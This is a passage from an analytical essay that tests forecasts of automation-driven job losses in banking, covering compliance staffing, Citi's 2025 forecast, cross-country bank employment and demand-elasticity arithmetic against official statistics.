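Official counts of people in the two occupations, multiplied by their average pay, put the labour cost at roughly 0.7 percent of the lenders' total wage bill in 2007 and 1.5 percent in 2016. The consultancy McKinsey put the cost of compliance at more than 10 percent of major banks' operating spending, or around $270 billion a year. McKinsey's figure presumably includes software, lawyers and staff in other occupations, which the wage estimate leaves out. Banks and their lobby groups also benefit when compliance looks expensive, because they use such figures to argue for lighter rules. An auditor can treat the wage estimate as a minimum and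 figures from banks, such as BBVA's, as closer to a maximum.

If the two occupations had kept their 2007 share of staff, lenders would have employed about 11,000 people in them in 2023 instead of 38,510. The extra 27,000 jobs are about a tenth of the 270,000 teller jobs that disappeared from finance between 2007 and 2025. Even if banks hired three times as many compliance workers under other job titles, regulation would have replaced well under half of the lost teller jobs.

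That calculation overstates the effect of regulation by attributing the whole increase to it. Size thresholds in the law allow a cleaner comparison. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied its stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Economists could compare staffing at banks just above and just below $50 billion, before and after each change. If the larger banks added compliance staff after 2010 and cut them after 2018, and the smaller ones did neither, the rules would be the likely cause. Banks that deliberately stayed below the threshold would complicate the comparison.

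The timing gives some support to another cause. Bain thought that fines might have peaked in 2016, and most of the post-crisis rules were in force by then, but the number of compliance staff kept growing for at least seven more years. However, compliance professionals expected more rules. In Thomson Reuters' survey, 78 percent expected regulators to publish more in 2021, the highest figure since 2013.

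### Job titles, work sent abroad and growth in other industries

Part of the growth in financial examiners may come from reclassifying existing workers. In 2007 lenders employed 33,130 people in a leftover category, "financial specialists, all other". By 2011 the number had risen to 46,180, although total employment at lenders had fallen by 12 percent. By 2016 it had dropped to about 15,600, while the number of financial examiners had more than doubled. The later columns of the table leave out mortgage companies and similar lenders, which explains some of the drop, but statisticians or employers probably also moved some people from the leftover category to the examiners' one. If so, much of the hiring happened soon after the crisis, as one would expect, and appears in the table later than it occurred.

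Relabelling between compliance officers and examiners can't explain the rise since 2016, because both groups grew. Moves from other job titles still could.

Offshoring makes the American counts a poor test of Lumb's forecast in particular. He said that banks had already moved many jobs compiling and checking customers' data to cheaper countries, and that the next wave of automation would make those jobs disappear. If a bank automates work in Manila, the American counts won't fall, so Lumb could have been right about thousands of jobs worldwide while the number of compliance officers in New York went on rising. Only the banks know how many compliance staff they have in each country, and they rarely publish those numbers.

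The most serious problem with crediting bank regulation for the growth in compliance jobs is that these jobs grew faster in the rest of the private sector than in finance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* lists 231,910 compliance officers, of whom about 144,000 worked in government and at least 23,000 in finance, leaving at most 64,000 in the rest of the private sector. By 2025 the number in finance had slightly more than doubled, to about 52,000, and the number in the rest of the private sector had more than tripled, to about 231,000.

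Company head offices, including those of some banks, are a separate industry in these figures. Even if every head-office compliance officer were counted as a bank employee, growth in finance would be about 2.4 times, still slower than elsewhere. Hospitals, drug companies and firms that hold personal data also employ compliance officers, and the crisis rules did not apply to them. Something broader seems to have increased the number of compliance officers everywhere, perhaps more regulation in general or a fashion for the job title.

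Changes in the federal count can also distort the national total of compliance officers. The total fell by 9 percent between 2007 and 2011, to 210,510, according to the May 2011 edition of the same survey. The federal count fell by 36,850, while the number outside the federal government rose by 11 percent. Much of the federal drop probably came from a change in definition rather than automation, because the bureau had renamed the occupation and now excluded airport security screeners. In the household survey, published by FRED, the number of full-time compliance officers rose from 125,000 in 2007 to 183,000 in 2010.

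### Lighter rules and AI in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have been loosening rules for banks since 2025, and AI tools can now read a customer's file and draft the explanation for closing an alert. Either change could reduce compliance hiring, but neither effect is visible in the official counts so far. The United States had 418,000 compliance officers in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, and 436,400 in 2025. The 2025 figure already exceeds the 430,300 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected for 2034.

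That jump is weak evidence about the effect of AI, because the 2025 figure partly reflects bank staffing in late 2022. No occupational count for 2026 exists yet. Total employment at lenders was almost unchanged between July and October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but compliance staff are too small a share of that total for a change in their number to show.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has lowered its projected growth rate for financial examiners, but the number it expects at the end of the projection period has hardly changed. Its previous projection, reported in O*NET OnLine's *Ohio Employment Trends*, had their number growing by 19 percent between 2024 and 2034, from 65,100 to 77,200. Its current one, in *Financial Examiners*, is for 9 percent growth between 2025 and 2035. That growth would add 6,500 jobs, which implies about 72,000 examiners in 2025 and 79,000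 in 2035. The rate fell mainly because so much of the growth had already happened, so the lower rate is not a clear sign that the bureau is allowing for AI.

The bureau projects that the number of compliance officers will grow 4 percent, to 453,100 in 2035, because of the need to comply with laws and regulations. Deregulation could make this projection wrong even if nothing changed at banks. Government employs 35 percent of compliance officers, so a 10 percent cut in its compliance staff would remove about 15,000 jobs, more than a quarter of the number of compliance officers in finance.

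If banks do start to shrink their compliance departments, they may not need many layoffs. The bureau expects 32,700 openings for compliance officers a year, and all but about 1,700 of them are to replace people who leave. Those leavers make up about 7 percent of the workforce each year. A bank with the same turnover would halve its compliance department in a little over nine years if it stopped hiring. Farley's forecast could therefore still come true through attrition, long after he made it.

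## Checking the forecasts for whole banks and whole countries

Tellers, floor traders and compliance officers each make up a small part of a bank's staff, so a forecaster can be right about one of these groups and wrong about the whole bank. Between 2015 and 2019, analysts at Citi and Wells Fargo and two former bank chief executives forecast that total bank employment would fall by between a tenth and a half. Citi's forecast is the easiest to check because it gives a starting number, a final number and an end date, which was the end of 2025. Its final number was about 30 percent too low for the United States and 28 percent too low for Europe.

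### Citi's forecast for 2025

Citi's March 2016 report *Digital Disruption* (Ghose, Tian and colleagues, 2016) forecast that the number of staff at American banks would fall from 2.57 million in 2015 to 1.80 million in 2025, and at European banks from 2.89 million to 1.82 million. Branches and their staff made up about 65 percent of a large bank's retail costs, and the analysts thought automation could remove much of that. They expected the decline in staff to speed up from about 2 percent a year to 3 percent. Roessner's 1984 forecast for bank clerks had also depended on faster savings in later years.

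The American figure is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll count for "credit intermediation", which includes mortgage companies and payment processors as well as banks. It was 2.564 million in December 2025, according to *All Employees, Credit Intermediation and Related Activities* (2026). The European figure is the European Central Bank's count of bank employees in the 28 countries then in the European Union, including the United Kingdom. Citi's chart labels it 2015, but it matches the total for the end of 2014 in the report's country table.

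The European count for 2025 needs to include the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU. The remaining 27 countries had 2,130,467 bank employees in 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Banking sector*, which reports the Italian bank union Fabi's analysis of the central bank's data. British banks employed 388,000 people in 2024, according to *Key facts about UK-based financial and related professional services 2026*, published by the industry's lobby group, TheCityUK. The two figures add up to about 2.52 million.

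The table compares both forecasts with a baseline that continues the rate of change from 2010 to 2014. Job figures are in millions.

| | Start | Citi's forecast | Baseline | Counted | Percent error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.57 | 1.80 | 2.60 | 2.56 | −30% | 24 |
| Europe, with the UK | 2.89 | 1.82 | 2.35 | 2.52 | −28% | 4 |

Citi expected banks in Europe and the United States to shed a combined 1.84 million jobs, but they shed about 380,000, nearly all in Europe. The European decline slowed to a little over 1 percent a year instead of speeding up to 3 percent. The American baseline was almost exactly right, so the relative error there looks extreme. Citi's analysts had noticed that most of the American cuts came between 2006 and 2009 and that the total had been fairly stable since, but they still forecast a steep fall.

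Citi's U.S. forecast can easily look correct when compared with the wrong series. Its starting figure of 2.57 million jobs included lenders that don't take deposits. Deposit-taking institutions alone had 1.78 million jobs in November 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Depository Credit Intermediation* (2025), almost the same as the 1.80 million Citi forecast. In Europe, comparing 2.89 million with the current EU total of 2.13 million gives a fall of 26 percent, but about half of that is because the total no longer includes the United Kingdom.

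The same mistake seems to have inflated Fabi's claim that European banks lost 921,903 employees between 2010 and 2025. The union's total for 2010 is about 370,000 higher than the total for the 27 current EU members in *Banking in Europe*, a statistical report by the European Banking Federation (Saravia and Desouza, 2025). By the report's figures, the loss was about 550,000, or 21 percent. The report also contains an error, since its text gives the fall since 2008 as about 115,000 while the chart on the same page shows almost 600,000.

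Citi's European forecast was also inconsistent. Citi predicted a cut of around 30 percent in the text, but its figures went from 2.89 million staff to 1.82 million, a cut of 37 percent. A 30 percent cut would have left 2.02 million staff, still 20 percent below the actual number.

Citi's forecast for branches was much more accurate. It thought banks in rich countries could cut their branches by another 30 to 50 percent from 2013 levels. The European Central Bank's *EU structural financial indicators* (2026) lists 211,123 domestic branches in the 27 EU countries in 2013 and 122,889 bank offices at the end of 2025, a fall of 42 percent. Citi also expected the decline in American tellers to speed up, and it did.

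Branches can close much faster than banks shed staff because many bank employees work outside branches. Between 2015 and 2025, the number of branches in the 27 countries fell by 35 percent and the number of bank staff fell by 13 percent, so the average number of bank employees per branch rose from about 13 to 17.

### Jenkins and Pandit

Antony Jenkins made his forecast in a speech in November 2015, four months after Barclays dismissed him as chief executive. Slater reported for Reuters that Jenkins said the number of branches and people employed in financial services might fall by as much as 50 percent over ten years, and by at least 20 percent "even in a less harsh scenario". This is a wide range, equivalent to a compounded decline of 2.2 to 6.7 percent a year.

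Jenkins's forecast referred to the whole financial sector, and it was wrong about jobs there. Since 2011, employment in financial services has fallen by only 1 percent in Britain and has grown by 17 percent in the United States and 16 percent in France, according to Boston Consulting Group's *The UK Financial Services Sector Has Lost Its Edge* (2026). The forecast is little more accurate if he meant only banks.

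| Jenkins's forecast: down 20 to 50 percent | Change |
|---|---|
| Jobs at American lenders, 2015 to 2025 | Up less than 1% |
| Bank staff in the 27 EU countries, 2015 to 2025 | Down 13% |
| Bank jobs in the United Kingdom, 2014 to 2024 | Down 4% |
| Bank staff in Spain, 2014 to 2025 | Down 18% |
| Bank branches in the 27 EU countries, 2015 to 2025 | Down 35% |

Even Spain, which has cut bank jobs more deeply than any other large European country, fell just short of the minimum he forecast for the decade. His forecast for branches came true in the EU. The number of American branches fell by about 22 percent between 2010 and 2023, but that period is longer than a decade, so the American decline over his forecast period was probably near the bottom of his range.

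Jenkins later raised his forecast. As head of 10x, which sells banking software, he told the BBC that he expected at least another 50 percent of branches to close in five to ten years and staff numbers to fall by 50 percent or more, according to City AM's *Ctrl Alt Delete*.

Vikram Pandit, who ran Citigroup during the financial crisis, gave a shorter deadline. In September 2017 he said that technology could eliminate some 30 percent of banking jobs in five years, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Citi CEO Says 30% of Bank Jobs at Risk From Technology* (2017), and he gave back-office work as his example. But Bach (2017), writing in Fortune about the same interview, reported a 30 percent cut "in certain roles", which is a very different forecast. If back-office staff were a fifth of a bank's employees, cutting 30 percent of them would reduce its workforce by 6 percent.

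The broad version of Pandit's forecast failed in both the United States and the European Union, where a forecast of no change would have been closer. American lenders had 2.66 million jobs in 2017 and 2.72 million in 2022, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Finance and Insurance* (2025), an annual series that includes the self-employed. The number of bank staff in the 27 EU countries fell by 9 percent over the same five years.

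Employment totals cannot show whether the narrow version of his forecast came true, because neither report defines the roles he meant. A 30 percent cut in five years would be faster than the decline in tellers, which was one of the steepest in finance. The number of tellers fell by about 4.3 percent a year between 2016 and 2025, a rate equivalent to losing about 20 percent of jobs in five years.

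### Forecasts that are not yet due

In October 2019 Mike Mayo, a bank analyst at Wells Fargo, forecast that American banks would cut 200,000 jobs over the next decade. Liu (2019), in *The Robot Revolution Will Wipe Out 200,000 U.S. Banking Jobs*, reported that he expected back-office, branch, call-centre and corporate staff to fall by a fifth to a third, with technology, sales and advisory jobs less affected. If the first four groups account for all 200,000 losses, they had between 600,000 and a million workers, or 30 to 50 percent of the roughly 2 million people at American banks. Wells Fargo declined to give the media the full report, so outsiders could not check how Mayo reached his figure.

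If the forecast cuts had come at an even 20,000 a year, banks would have cut about 125,000 jobs by the end of 2025. Banks with federal deposit insurance had 2,047,142 full-time-equivalent staff then, according to the FDIC's *Balance Sheet* (2026). The Daily Upside's *U.S. Banks Could Slash 10% of Jobs in Next 10 Years* put the number at about 2 million throughout the 2010s. The earlier figure is rounded, but a fall of 125,000 would still be visible, and the figures show no such fall. In 2025 the total dropped by 4,400.

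Mayo may have meant gross losses, though. He cautioned that "new job additions could make the reductions less", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *200,000 Banking Jobs Could Be Lost To Artificial Intelligence*. If the number of tellers fell at a steady rate between 2016 and 2025, about 100,000 teller jobs have disappeared since 2019. Some of those tellers worked at credit unions, which the FDIC does not insure, but gross losses could still be close to the pace he forecast, even though no net loss is visible.

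In May 2021 Mayo's team again forecast that banks could cut 200,000 jobs in the next decade, this time because non-bank competitors were forcing them to become more efficient, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Banks Could Shed 200,000 Jobs in Decade in Efficiency Drive* (2021). This moved the deadline from 2029 to 2031. An auditor should score both forecasts, because otherwise the team could repeat the same number indefinitely and never be wrong.

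Both times, Mayo said the cuts would be the biggest reduction in American bank staff in history. Employment at American lenders of all kinds fell by almost 400,000 between 2006 and 2010, about twice his figure. Many of those jobs were at mortgage companies, so he could still be right about banks alone. Deloitte's 1995 forecast of 450,000 lost bank jobs was much larger than Mayo's.

Autonomous Research's 2018 figure is closer to Frey and Osborne's estimate of what machines could do than to a forecast, though it is often quoted as one. *How Artificial Intelligence is Transforming Financial Services* estimated that AI could replace over $1 trillion of the industry's costs and that this would "affect" 2.5 million employees in the United States. The firm expected the costs to be "exposed" to AI by 2030, but did not say how many of these employees would lose their jobs. The property-technology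 site CREtech nevertheless ran the headline *AI Could Kill 2.5 Million Financial Jobs* and gave the period as 15 years.

If the number is read as a forecast of net losses by 2030, about 1.5 million jobs should have gone by the end of 2025. American finance and insurance had 6.76 million jobs that December, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Finance and Insurance* (2026). To have lost that many, the industry would have needed more than 8 million jobs in 2018, far more than it has ever had. The headline's version is therefore badly off course, while Autonomous's own version contains no employment number to check.

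### The same machines in different countries

Banks in rich countries could buy much the same software and offer similar phone apps, but their staffing changed very differently. The table splits the period at 2014, when the worst of the financial and euro-area crises had passed. Figures are in thousands.

| | 2008 | 2014 | Latest | 2008 to 2014 | Since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (all lenders) | 2,785 | 2,590 | 2,606 (2025) | −7% | +1% |
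| United Kingdom | 491 | 403 | 388 (2024) | −18% | −4% |
| France | 425 | 411 | 378 (2025) | −3% | −8% |
| Italy | 338 | 300 | 258 (2025) | −11% | −14% |
| Spain | 276 | 202 | 166 (2025) | −27% | −18% |
| Netherlands | 116 | 94 | 80 (2024) | −19% | −15% |
| Sweden | 41 | 41 | 53 (2024) | −1% | +30% |
| All 27 current EU members | 2,790 | 2,486 | 2,130 (2025) | −11% | −14% |

The American figure for 2025 comes from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Finance and Insurance* (2026). The European figures up to 2014 come from Ghose and colleagues, except the EU total, which comes from Saravia and Desouza. The later European figures come from Saravia and Desouza, Il Sole 24 Ore and TheCityUK. The European Central Bank reported that EU bank staff fell by 0.8 percent in 2025, which implies that it has lowered its 2024 count by about 45,000. The revision probably affects mainly Germany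 and France, so part of the French fall since 2014 may come from the revision rather than from a real drop in staff. Germany is missing from the table because its older and newer counts do not match.

Spain had the deepest cuts of any country in the table. Its banks lost about 110,000 employees between 2008 and 2025, two-thirds of them in the first six years, after a property crash and the rescue of local savings banks. Staff fell by about 5 percent a year until 2014 and by less than 2 percent a year afterwards. If phones and automation had been the main cause, the decline should have been faster after 2014, when far more customers had banking apps.

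Ghose and colleagues gave a similar explanation for other sharp falls before 2014. They attributed cuts of around 30 percent in both Greece and Ireland to severe crises, and the cuts in the United Kingdom, Denmark and the Netherlands to mergers. Bank staff fell by 3 percent in France and 6 percent in Germany, which had no comparable upheaval. If the French figure is a fair guide to the effect of technology alone in those years, technology accounts for only a small part of Spain's 27 percent fall.

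That calculation probably understates the role of technology, because a crisis can push a bank to automate. A profitable bank may keep staff it no longer needs, but a newly rescued bank has to cut costs, and software lets it do so without losing as many customers. Citi's analysts similarly expected low interest rates and weak profits to make banks use automation they had been slow to adopt. Spanish banks might have cut fewer jobs in 2012 if their customers had been without cash machines or websites.

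The number of branches at the start mattered too. Spain had 10 percent of the bank staff in the 27 countries in 2008, but it accounts for 29 percent of the branches closed since then. Its banks had many small offices, so they had more to close when customers went online. In Italy, branches fell by 43 percent and staff by 20 percent between 2010 and 2025. To slow the decline, Italian banks and unions agreed that banks would pay into a fund for older workers who leave voluntarily, and an unwritten agreement calls for one new recruit for every two departures.

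The three Nordic countries in Citi's data are the hardest to explain by technology alone. By 2016 Nordic banks had closed around half of their branches, and Citi considered them among the most automated in the world. Between 2008 and 2014, Danish banks cut their staff by 30 percent and Finnish banks by 14 percent, while staffing at Swedish banks barely changed. Swedish banks have since added about 12,000 jobs. That is a large rise for a small country and may partly reflect a change in which firms count as banks, but there is no evidence in the figures that Sweden's early move to digital banking halved its bank workforce.

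German banks began cutting jobs long before smartphones. Their staff fell by 255,351, or a third, between 2000 and 2025, and more than 60 percent of that fall came before 2010. Il Sole 24 Ore attributes the decline to gradual mergers in a system with unusually many savings and cooperative banks. Across the EU, the number of banks has fallen by 39 percent since 2009, about twice as fast as the number of bank employees.

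### Jobs that leave the bank but stay in finance

Bank employment can fall while finance employment rises. Since 2011, French banks have cut about 11 percent of their staff, while jobs across French financial services have grown by 16 percent. In Britain, banks lost about 66,000 jobs over roughly the same period, but the whole financial sector of 1.1 million jobs shrank by about 11,000. Insurers, fund managers and other financial firms must therefore have added around 55,000, though the figures are approximate and come from different sources.

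Some of that growth is work that banks used to do themselves. Suppose an American bank has 1,000 employees, all in the United States. It transfers 100 card-processing staff to a payment company and sells its mortgage business, which employs another 100, to a lender that takes no deposits. It then closes a support office of 100 people and hires 100 others to do the same work at its own centre in India. No machine has replaced anyone, but different measures of employment now give different results.

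| Count | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the bank's annual report, worldwide | 1,000 | 800 |
| US jobs at deposit-taking banks | 1,000 | 700 |
| US jobs at all lenders and payment processors, the series Citi used | 1,000 | 900 |
| People doing the work, worldwide | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A forecaster who predicted a 30 percent cut in bank jobs could cite the second row as support, although the same number of people still do the work. Only the third row is unaffected when jobs move between banks and other American lenders, so Citi chose a sensible series. No official statistics cover the last row, so nobody can say how many of the jobs cut by European and American banks have moved to cheaper countries.

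Banks also help other lenders grow. Loans by insured American banks grew 6.8 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, mainly because of loans to financial firms that take no deposits and loans for buying securities, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). When a bank lends to such a firm, which then lends to a household or business, the firm's staff assess the final borrower, and the bank needs only a few people to manage its one large loan.

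However, work moving out of banks explains little of the job growth in American finance. The sector has added almost a million jobs since 2011, a rise of 17 percent, and lenders of all kinds provided about 25,000 of them. Most of the rest came from insurance and the securities industry, where firms mainly sell services other than those a bank branch offers.

Jobs outside banks don't always hold up better, either. Employment in the part of the industry that includes loan brokers and payment processors fell by 15 percent between 2021 and 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Finance and Insurance* (2026). Higher interest rates ended a mortgage boom during those years, and many loan brokers probably lost their jobs as a result. American lenders as a whole lost about 131,000 jobs over the same four years.

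Employment at American lenders fell by another 26,000 in the first four months of 2026. That is about 3 percent a year, the rate Citi had forecast for the previous decade. But the decline then stopped, and the unadjusted count was almost the same in August as in April, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Credit Intermediation and Related Activities* (2026). Insurers, not banks, lost most of the 19,700 jobs that disappeared from American finance in the year to February 2026, according to KBRA Financial Intelligence (2026).

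## Working out why the forecasts missed

Citi's analysts were roughly right about European bank branches but badly wrong about bank staff. Many earlier forecasts missed in a similar way, because the machines arrived but most of the jobs stayed. One way to locate the error in such a forecast is to split the change in employment into parts and see which part the forecaster misjudged.

### Splitting a change in employment

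Hunt and Hunt estimated how much the growth of the economy, the faster growth of finance and the change in clerks' staffing ratio each affected the number of American finance clerks. That number rose from 2,007,000 in 1972 to 2,750,000 in 1982.

All American jobs grew by 21.1 percent over the decade, and at that rate finance would have gained 424,000 clerks. But finance itself grew by about 44 percent, so clerks would have gained another 457,000 jobs if they had kept their share of the industry. Their share fell from about 46 percent to about 44 percent, which in an industry of 6.27 million people meant 138,000 fewer clerks:

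743,000 = 424,000 + 457,000 − 138,000

The table gives the same breakdown for tellers, in thousands of jobs, with the growth of the economy and the industry combined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics made the projection for 1982 to 1995, and Hunt and Hunt broke it down.

| | Jobs at start | Growth of economy and industry | Change in staffing ratio | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance clerks, 1972–1982 | 2,007 | +881 | −138 | +743 |
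| Tellers, 1982–1995, as projected | 471 | +152 | −11 | +142 |
| Tellers in finance, 2007–2025 | 591 | +56 | −326 | −270 |

The bureau assumed that cash machines and all other staffing changes would remove only 11,000 teller jobs in thirteen years. It projected 613,000 tellers for 1995 and later counted 545,000. If it was right about growth, these changes removed about 79,000 jobs, seven times as many as it had assumed.

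Tellers' share of finance jobs halved after 2007, but slow growth in finance employment also caused much of the fall in teller jobs. Finance employment grew by 44 percent in the ten years to 1982 and by only 9 percent in the eighteen years after 2007. At the earlier pace it would have nearly doubled after 2007, and even with tellers at today's low share of jobs, the industry would employ about 565,000 of them, 4 percent fewer than in 2007. The comparison is rough because the figures for the two periods come from different surveys.

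### What the split cannot prove

Hunt and Hunt warned that the split does not explain cause and effect. Staffing ratios in an industry must add up to 100 percent, so one group's share can change because of what happens to another. If a bank with 50 clerks and 50 other workers hires an outside firm to replace 20 of its guards and cleaners, clerks rise from 50 to 62.5 percent of its staff, although their work has not changed.

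Employment grew by 48 percent in banking and 26 percent in insurance over the decade. Banks also employed proportionally more clerks, who made up 71.5 percent of their employees in 1982, compared with 53.6 percent at insurers. Banking's faster growth alone would therefore have raised clerks' share of finance jobs. The share fell instead, so banks and insurers may have displaced more than 138,000 clerks.

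A falling ratio doesn't necessarily mean automation, either. Clerks in public administration lost 9.1 percent of their 1972 jobs through falling ratios, compared with 6.9 percent in finance, yet nobody thought government led in office automation. Hunt and Hunt suggested that officials with tight budgets may have cut clerks first.

The growth figures can also include effects of technology. If computers made banking cheaper and customers bought more of it, some of the 457,000 jobs that clerks gained from the growth of finance were due to computers. If computers had reduced the need for every kind of bank worker by the same proportion, staffing ratios would not have changed, and the lost jobs would have appeared only as slower growth in banking.

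Hunt and Hunt also looked for the effect of computers in productivity figures, but could not find it. After 1966–67, investment per employee in finance and insurance grew about five times as much as the private-sector average, but output per hour in banking and insurance grew more slowly than in the private sector as a whole. Hunt and Hunt thought the figures might be flawed, or that firms might be investing to improve service rather than to save labour.

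### How much output must grow to keep jobs level

The loan clerks in the earlier example needed a third more applications to stay busy after software saved a quarter of their time. In general, if labour per unit of output falls by a share *s*, employment stays level only if output grows by

1 / (1 − s) − 1

The required growth rises faster than the saving. A saving of 10 percent requires growth of 11 percent, a saving of 30 percent requires 43 percent, and a saving of 50 percent requires 100 percent.

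Roessner estimated that by 2000 banks would need 58.8 percent less clerical time for the same work. To keep the number of clerks steady, output would have had to grow by 4.5 percent a year, reaching 2.43 times its 1980 level. His forecast that a quarter of the jobs would disappear depended on his assumption that output would grow by only 3.0 percent a year, to 1.82 times its 1980 level. The gap was wider in his insurance forecast, which assumed growth of 1.8 percent a year when 4.3 percent was needed to keep the number of clerks steady.

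This rule is arithmetic. Its two sides always match when labour per unit is calculated from the final job count, so the rule can't explain an outcome. It is useful before the outcome is known, when a forecaster has separate estimates of the saving and of the growth in output and can see how close they are.

### When lower prices bring in more customers

Hunt and Hunt objected that Roessner had ignored the extra business that cheaper office work would bring in. Suppose clerks' pay is half the cost of handling a loan, and software cuts their time per loan by 30 percent. The cost per loan then falls by 15 percent, and if competition forces lenders to pass on the whole saving, the fee falls by 15 percent too.

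Let *k* be the share of cost that goes on the workers whose time the machine saves, and *e* the demand elasticity. If the machine itself costs nothing, employment changes by the factor

(1 − s) × (1 − ks)^(−e)

The term (1 − s) is the labour that each loan still needs, and the rest is the growth in loans that the lower fee brings. With *s* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.5, a lender that starts with 100 clerks and 100 loans a day ends up with these numbers:

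| Demand elasticity | Loans a day | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 |
| 1 | 118 | 82 |
| 2.2 | 143 | 100 |
| 3 | 163 | 114 |

The software adds jobs for clerks only if the elasticity exceeds about 2.2. If clerks' pay were only a tenth of the cost, the fee would fall by 3 percent, and the elasticity would have to be almost 12. Lower prices are therefore unlikely to save jobs in a small occupation whose tasks a machine takes over, though the extra business can create jobs for colleagues in other occupations.

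The cost of the software makes the condition harder to meet. If it costs 5 cents for every dollar the lender used to spend on a loan, the fee falls by 10 percent instead of 15, and the elasticity must exceed 3.4. Hunt and Hunt cite an estimate by the research firm International Data Corporation that five years of direct labour savings usually covered no more than half the cost of installing an office system. In that case there is no saving to pass on. The firm estimated that buyers had to justify the systems by better quality, which can also attract customers but is not in the formula.

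Roessner's result would not have held if output had been a third higher than he assumed, and even a modest response of demand to lower prices would have raised output that much. If clerks' pay was 30 percent of banks' costs, a price elasticity of about 1.5 would have been enough, and if it was half, about 0.8. These cost shares are only illustrations, and his trend may already include some of the response, because banks were buying computers during the years he based it on.

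### Why demand may stop responding

James Bessen, whose explanation for the survival of bank tellers appears earlier, also has a broader theory of how demand changes over time. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen 2018) treats labour as the only cost, so *k* equals 1. The price then falls as fast as labour per unit, and employment rises if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

He starts from the idea that people value different uses of a product differently. A first set of clothes is worth a high price, while curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. When the price is high, most uses are too expensive, so a price cut makes many of them affordable. Once people can afford nearly everything they want cloth for, further cuts add little to demand.

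Suppose a payment service has 100 possible uses, and their values to customers are spread evenly from $0 to $10. The service's only cost is labour, at $20 an hour.

| Price | Uses customers pay for | Hours of work per use | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 20 | 0.40 | 8 |
| $5 | 50 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| $2 | 80 | 0.10 | 8 |
| $1 | 90 | 0.05 | 4.5 |

Automation creates work as it cuts the price from $8 to $5, but the same technology then removes much more work than it created as it cuts the price from $5 to $1.

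Bessen tested the theory on three American manufacturing industries. Over the nineteenth century output per worker in cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so employment grew. By his estimates the elasticity later collapsed in all three industries:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
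| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The model fits the history of demand closely, but that is weaker support than it seems. Bessen assumed that the values people place on different uses follow a lognormal curve, a lopsided version of the bell curve, which means the elasticity always falls as the price falls. Fitting the model to the data could therefore estimate how far the elasticity fell and when it passed 1, but could not test whether it fell at all.

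Bessen supposes for the sake of argument that demand for many financial services is highly elastic today and would become less so if AI made them much cheaper. He does not estimate the elasticity. The rise and fall in the number of tellers may not support his supposition, because his model requires that a product has no close substitute whose price is changing much. Banking by phone was a close substitute for visiting a branch, and it was becoming cheaper and easier, so tellers could have lost their jobs to it even if people wanted more banking than ever.

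### What researchers know about demand for finance

There is no good general estimate of the elasticity in the formula. *Checking Accounts*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study, set out to measure how depositors react to charges, including fees for using a live teller, because no such estimates existed.

Later work suggests that a single estimate of demand elasticity would not be enough. Tanner, Zanzalari and colleagues (2021), in *Demand elasticity for deposit services at U.S. retail banks*, found that savers moved their deposits more readily in response to the interest banks paid when the central bank's main rate was above 2 percent. A forecaster who measured this response during the 2010s, when rates were mostly low, could therefore have underestimated it for 2023.

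Customers also respond to travel costs and speed. McDevitt and Sojourner (2016), in *Demand, Regulation, and Welfare on the Margin of Alternative Financial Services*, used a change in one bank's cheque-cashing fees to show that customers were almost two and a half times as responsive to price as to the cost of travel. Account holders were 65.5 percent more likely to cash a cheque instead of depositing it when the deposit took one more day to clear. A machine that only made the service faster could therefore increase or reduce demand for it without changing the price.

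These studies mostly describe customers choosing between banks or between services, but the formula requires the response of the whole market. If one bank cuts its fees and takes 1,000 customers from another, demand for its services looks very elastic, but the two banks together have no more work. Using that elasticity in the formula would make automation look much better for jobs than it is.

### Counting the errors

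Fourteen forecasters in the preceding sections predicted that machines or cheaper technology would remove finance jobs or branches: Nora and Minc, Roessner, Leontief and Duchin, Andersen Consulting, the Bank Administration Institute with First Manhattan, Deloitte, Litan, Jenkins, Citi, Lumb, RBS, Farley, Opimas and Pandit. The count leaves out official projections, unnamed analysts and forecasts that are not yet due, such as Mayo's.

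The forecasts by Nora and Minc, Lumb, and RBS can't be checked against public figures. The other eleven forecasters have so far been wrong about jobs, or about American branches by the date they gave. That count includes Pandit, if his forecast is read as covering all banking jobs. Several of the eleven made more than one error.

| Error | Forecasters | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Left out growth in demand, or its response to price | Roessner; Leontief and Duchin; Deloitte | 3 |
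| Missed the effect of laws that added work or let banks expand | Andersen; Bank Administration Institute; Deloitte; Farley | 4 |
| Assumed that savings would come quickly and in full | Roessner; Leontief and Duchin; Deloitte; Citi | 4 |
| Expected a real decline too early | Roessner; Leontief and Duchin; Andersen; Bank Administration Institute; Deloitte | 5 |
| Took tasks for jobs, or branches for staff | Litan; Jenkins; Citi; Pandit | 4 |
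| Can look right or wrong depending on the category | Leontief and Duchin; Litan; Citi | 3 |

The number of missed forecasts attributed to demand is probably too low. Hunt and Hunt could identify the error in Roessner's work, and in Leontief and Duchin's, because both had published their methods. Bankers who gave a percentage in a speech or an interview left no comparable record of their methods to examine.

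Changes in the law can affect the number of finance jobs more than automation or the price of the work does. When states let banks open more branches, the number of branches could grow regardless of what tellers cost. Compliance is an even clearer case, because a bank does not run more compliance checks when they become cheaper.

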